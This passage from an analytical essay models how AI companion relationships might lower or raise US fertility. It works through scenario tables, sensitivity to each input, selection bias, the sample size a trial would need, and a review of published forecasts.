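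The panel's question also counted emotional support and social interaction, so the number of people with an AI partner would be much smaller. But young adults are nearly twice as likely as adults in general to use chatbots for company. If that stayed true, about half of young adults would be daily companion users in 2040. For 10% of all young adults to be in AI relationships, a fifth of those users would need to be in one. For 40%, four-fifths would.

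Nobody has measured the reduction in users' chance of entering a union, because the trials so far didn't count new couples. The figure is an average, so a reduction of 10% could mean that every user is 10% less likely to find a partner, or that one in ten stops looking and the rest are unaffected. In the Reddit community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, 9.5% of posts described emotional dependency or addiction, but a dependent user may still be dating.

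In the version of the search model where both people must agree, a user who accepts 40 out of 100 candidates has a 16% chance of a match each year. To lower that chance by 20%, a companion would have to make the user accept only 32, and to lower it by 40%, only 24. With a discount rate of 20% a year, the value of single life would have to rise from 44 to about 58 in the first case and 70 in the second, on a scale where the best possible partner is worth 100. A 40% reduction is therefore a very large effect if it comes from choosiness alone, though a user who also stopped going out could reach it more easily.

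The share of births in unions is much better known. Of American women who had a first child in 2022–2024, 62% were married, nearly a quarter lived with a partner and 16% were single, according to Ioele's *Women's Union Status at First Birth* (2026). The pattern is similar for later children. *Trends in Births to Single and Cohabiting Mothers Under 40, 1980-2018* (Guzzo, 2021) found that single mothers had between 15% and 18% of all births throughout that period. That leaves 82% to 85% in unions, rounded down to 80% in the cases below. The true figure depends on who the users are, since about 96% of first births to women with a bachelor's degree occur in unions, compared with about 70% among women who went no further than high school.

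The search model also gives a rough starting estimate of the recovery share. Suppose a companion lowers a user's yearly chance of forming a union by 20%, from 16% to 12.8%. After ten years, 74.6% of users have formed a union, compared with 82.5% without the companion. That is about 10% fewer, or half the 20% reduction in the yearly chance, so the recovery share is roughly one half. With a 40% reduction, it is only about two-fifths. The recovery share for births could be lower still, because couples who start late may have fewer children.

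In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) find that where one generation's lifetime birth rate has fallen low, the rates of later generations have not rebounded. They compare generations and don't follow individual women who delayed births, so their finding isn't an estimate of the recovery share, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who delays catches up.

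### Three cases

All three cases start from a total fertility rate of 1.60, the American figure for 2024.

| | Low | High | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults in sustained AI intimacy (assumed) | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Change in their chance of entering a union (assumed) | −20% | −40% | +5% |
| Share of births in unions | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery share (assumed) | 50% | 25% | 0% (all gains last) |
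| Change in births | −0.8% | −9.6% | +0.8% |
| Resulting TFR | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.61 |

In the low case, 10% of young adults become 20% less likely to form a union, so there are 2% fewer unions. Since 80% of births occur in unions, births fall by 1.6%. Half of the missing births happen later, so the lasting fall is 0.8%. In the United States that would be about 29,000 fewer births a year, compared with about 346,000 in the high case.

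The complement case assumes that practice with a chatbot makes users slightly more successful at dating. A 5% gain would raise a user's yearly chance of finding a partner from 16% to 16.8%. If half of the extra couples would have met later anyway, births would rise by 0.4% instead of 0.8%. The low and complement cases could also occur in the same country. If companions discouraged 10% of young adults and helped another 20%, births wouldn't change, even though 30% of young adults were in AI relationships.

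If AI intimacy spread quickly, yearly fertility figures could temporarily look worse than lifetime ones, because postponed births would disappear from the statistics years before they reappeared. The TFR could fall by up to 1.6% in the low case, to about 1.57, and by up to 12.8% in the high case, to about 1.40, before partly recovering. A forecast therefore has to state which measure of fertility it uses. Whether US fertility is at an all-time low also depends on the measure (Pew Research Center, *Is US fertility at an all-time low?*, 2026).

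The formula assumes that people whose would-be partner withdraws can find someone else. If they couldn't, and men and women withdrew equally, the falls in the low and high cases would nearly double. The formula also leaves out users who already have a partner. In the model of Japan in *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility*, better leisure technology lowers births mostly within marriage, and AI companions might have the same effect. If 5% of people in couples were heavy users and had 5% fewer children as a result, births would fall by another 0.2%.

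### Which input matters most

The fall is twelve times as large in the high case as in the low case, because use is four times as high, the reduction in users' chance of a union is twice as large, and the share of births never recovered is one and a half times as large. The next table starts from the low case and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Fall in births |
|---|---|---|
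| None | – | 0.8% |
| Sustained AI intimacy | 40% instead of 10% | 3.2% |
| Reduction in chance of a union | 40% instead of 20% | 1.6% |
| Recovery share | 25% instead of 50% | 1.2% |
| Births in unions | 84% instead of 80% | 0.84% |

The number of users contributes more than any other input to the difference between these two cases, but only the effect on each user's chance of a union can turn a fall in births into a rise. That effect is also the least known input. Surveys can track how many people use AI for romance, but measuring the effect on unions requires an experiment or a very good natural experiment.

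Exaggerated usage figures can also distort a forecast. Morell and Lawrence write that one in five teenagers reported a romantic relationship with a chatbot, but the survey they cite also counted students who knew someone in such a relationship. Putting that 20% into the formula could overstate the fall in births many times over.

### If users would have stayed single anyway

Selection could distort the forecast even more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young adults take up AI intimacy. Of the other 900, 80% form a union within ten years. The 100 users are shyer or less interested in relationships, and only 40% would have formed a union without AI. Their companions lower this to 32%, a true reduction of 20%.

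A survey would find that 32% of users had formed a union, compared with 80% of non-users. If researchers attributed the whole gap to companions, they would enter a 60% reduction in the formula and predict a 2.4% fall in births. But the group has actually lost 8 of the 760 unions that would have formed, or about 1.1%. With the other inputs from the low case, births fall by 0.4%, so the forecast is almost six times too high.

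Selection makes the comparison here exaggerate the effect on each user. It also makes the formula count users as 10% of the people who would have formed unions, when they were only about 5%. If none of the users would have formed a union even without AI companions, the companions would have no effect on births through partnering, however popular they became.

### Would the birth figures show it?

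If the effect in the low case is spread evenly over ten years, it lowers American births by 0.08% a year, or about 2,900. Chance alone produces changes of that size. If births varied only randomly around a constant average, the change from one year to the next would have a standard deviation of about 2,700.

American women had 22,500 fewer babies in 2025 than in 2024, and the age-specific rates that Hamilton and colleagues report imply that the TFR fell by about 0.026 in that one year. That is about twice the 0.013 fall in the low case over a decade.

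Birth rates also depend on estimates of how many women there are. The counts and rates in the same report imply that the number of women aged 25 to 29 rose by about 4% in a year, while the number aged 30 to 34 fell by nearly 3%. Ageing and migration explain some of this, and revised population estimates may too. A 1% error in the estimated number of women changes the birth rate by about 1%, which is more than the effect forecast in the low case.

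A rough calculation shows how large an effect on births would have to be for us to detect it. Suppose births follow a known trend, with random yearly changes of about 1% around it. Averaged over ten years, these changes have a standard error of 1% ÷ √10, or about 0.32% a year. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a new influence would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.9% a year. That comes to almost 9% over the decade. Only the high case is that large, and we still couldn't tell from the figures why births had fallen. In practice nobody knows what the trend would have been, so the effect would need to be larger.

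In 2021, 34 people predicted the 2025 US TFR on Metaculus, a public forecasting site (*What will the total fertility rate be in USA*, 2021). Their median was 1.62, with the middle half of the probability between 1.51 and 1.73. The actual figure, 1.57, fell within that range. But the range is more than 0.2 wide, while even the high case lowers the TFR by only 0.15.

### Earlier signs, and the size of a trial

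The effect of companions shrinks at each step from dating to births. In the low case, users' chance of a union falls by 20%, new unions among all young adults fall by 2%, and births fall by 0.8%. An effect should therefore be easiest to detect among users, and it should appear first in their dating, which responds long before births do.

National marriage figures would respond sooner than births, but many other things affect them too. A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Suppose that 10% of single people enter a union each year, and researchers want to detect a fall to 9%. The number of people they need in each group is

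*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* is 10% and *p₂* is 9%. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if companions had no effect, only one trial in twenty would appear to find an effect. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real, at 80%. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance, and here they add up to 0.1719. The difference between the groups is 0.01, or 0.0001 when squared. So *n* is about 7.85 × 0.1719 ÷ 0.0001, or roughly 13,500 people in each group and 27,000 in total.

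The required number depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Change in yearly union entry | Equivalent effect on users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 6% | High case | About 720 |
| 10% to 8% | Low case | About 3,200 |
| 10% to 9% | Half the low case | About 13,500 |
| 10% to 10.5% | Complement case | About 58,000 |

A trial with 6,400 people could therefore detect an effect on users that would not show up in national birth figures for decades. But people don't always do what researchers assign them. If half of the group with free access ignored the companion, a fall from 10% to 9% among those who used it would become a fall to 9.5% across the group. Researchers would then need about 55,000 people in each group, four times as many as if everyone had used it. People in the comparison group who downloaded a companion on their own would dilute the result in the same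 way.

A study that counted first dates would need fewer people, because first dates are more common than new unions. If 40% of single people went on a first date within three months and a companion lowered that to 36%, the proportional fall would again be a tenth, but 2,300 people in each group would be enough. The results would also come sooner, though researchers would still need to count unions later.

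### AI's other effects on births

AI's other effects on family life could be mistaken for an effect of companions. In the Institute for Family Studies essay, Hess argues that higher incomes tend to raise fertility among men but lower it among women. He reasons that if AI took more jobs from men, births could fall for that reason alone. Murphy and colleagues cite some evidence that AI has already reduced entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to it, although wages in those occupations have risen.

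Adserà gives a less one-sided account. She cites an International Monetary Fund report which found that women are more likely than men to work in jobs highly exposed to AI, but also stand to gain more from it. AI could lengthen working hours by making it easier to monitor employees, or make work more flexible for parents. It could also reduce housework. In one survey she describes, 65 AI researchers estimated that machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks within ten years (44% for housework and 28% for care).

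Some of these effects would also change the formula's inputs. Adserà cites research finding that industrial robots made American men less attractive as husbands and shifted births outside marriage. If AI did something similar, the share of births in unions could fall, and the same loss of unions would then prevent fewer births.

Job losses could produce the same figures as the low case. Suppose that one region has AI intimacy rates 10 percentage points higher than another, and that unemployment among its young men is also 4 points higher. If each point of unemployment lowers the number of new unions by 0.5%, that region will have 2% fewer new unions because of unemployment alone. The low case predicts the same gap from AI intimacy. Controlling for unemployment would help, but a graduate with a job may still put off marriage because she expects to lose her job. A randomised trial avoids this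 problem because both groups face the same job market.

### Forecasts already published

A testable forecast needs the size of the expected change and a date by which it should happen. A forecast about the effect of AI companions also needs a description of what would have happened without them.

The published warnings about births mostly lack all three. Hess writes that "the odds are that AI will hurt rather than help birthrates", but gives no date or amount. Wilcox's prediction of "new lows" would be correct after any further fall, since the American TFR was already at a record low in 2025. Morell and Lawrence describe a threat to marriage and fertility without estimating its size. Caixin Global's *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (2026) argues that AI lowers fertility by providing endless entertainment, including companions, and by making parents spend more on education.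 A fall in births wouldn't show which of these was responsible.

Adserà gives a horizon of about twenty years but calls several of the effects ambiguous and doesn't attempt a numerical estimate. That seems reasonable given how little evidence exists.

The expert panel's forecasts are much more precise, but they are about AI use, and summaries can make them sound more relevant to romance than they are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that experts expect 30% of adults to "use an AI companion daily" by 2040, but omits the panel's broad definition of companionship. The same passage says they expect AI to assist with 80% of American work hours by 2030, but the panel's figure was 18%.

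Prediction markets and forecasting sites have also hosted questions about AI companions, with limited success. In Metaculus' *What will be the largest customer base* (2021), forecasters estimated how many customers the largest romantic companion would have before 2025. Their median was 5.8 million, but the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous". An effect on births would be even harder to settle than a count of customers.

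In Manifold's play-money market *Will there be an AI Companion app*, traders gave a 67% chance that a companion app would reach 500 million monthly users before 2035. The market counts apps that offer only friendship and excludes general assistants such as ChatGPT, where many people's AI relationships begin. It could therefore resolve either way without showing how common AI intimacy had become.

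*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey of the same panel, uses a better format. Experts forecast each outcome twice, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress. For example, they expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The survey covered life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction, but not marriage or births.

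| Forecast | Outcome | Horizon | Size | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | Births | None | None | None |
| Morell and Lawrence | Marriage and births | None | None | None |
| Adserà | Differences in fertility between groups | About 20 years | None | None |
| Murphy and colleagues | Daily AI companionship | 2027, 2030 and 2040 | 10%, 15% and 30% | None, but a forecast of use doesn't need one |
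| Metaculus | US fertility rate | 2025 | 1.62 | None |
| Manifold | A companion app with 500 million monthly users | Before 2035 | 67% chance | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Health, growth and life satisfaction | Up to 2100 | Yes | Slow and rapid AI progress |

Comparing birth forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress wouldn't isolate the effect of companions, because rapid progress would also affect jobs and medicine. Experts could instead predict births if AI intimacy is common and if it is rare, but they would need to assume that everything else about AI is the same in both cases. Otherwise their forecasts could include other effects of AI, since a world with many AI relationships would probably also be one where AI had changed the job market.

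### Forecasts the evidence allows

A conditional range for births is defensible. Suppose that by 2036, 20% of young Americans have sustained intimate relationships with AI, which lowers their yearly chance of entering a union by 10% to 30%. If a quarter to a half of the missed births happen later, lifetime births would be 0.8% to 3.6% lower than in the same world without AI companions. From a total fertility rate of 1.60 births per woman, that is a fall of 0.01 to 0.06. Readers can challenge specific assumptions, and later evidence can narrow the range.

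Predictions about dating are also defensible, because a trial giving single people free access to a companion could test them in about a year. If a large trial found almost no change in unions, the high case would become very unlikely, even if companions were extremely popular. If it found a fall of 20% or more that lasted several years, the number of users would become the main thing to watch.

No single estimate of the effect on births is defensible yet. The three cases range from a 0.8% rise to a 9.6% fall, and there is no good basis for giving each a probability. Averaging them would produce a falsely precise number that depends almost entirely on a guess about how companions affect their users' chances of finding a partner.
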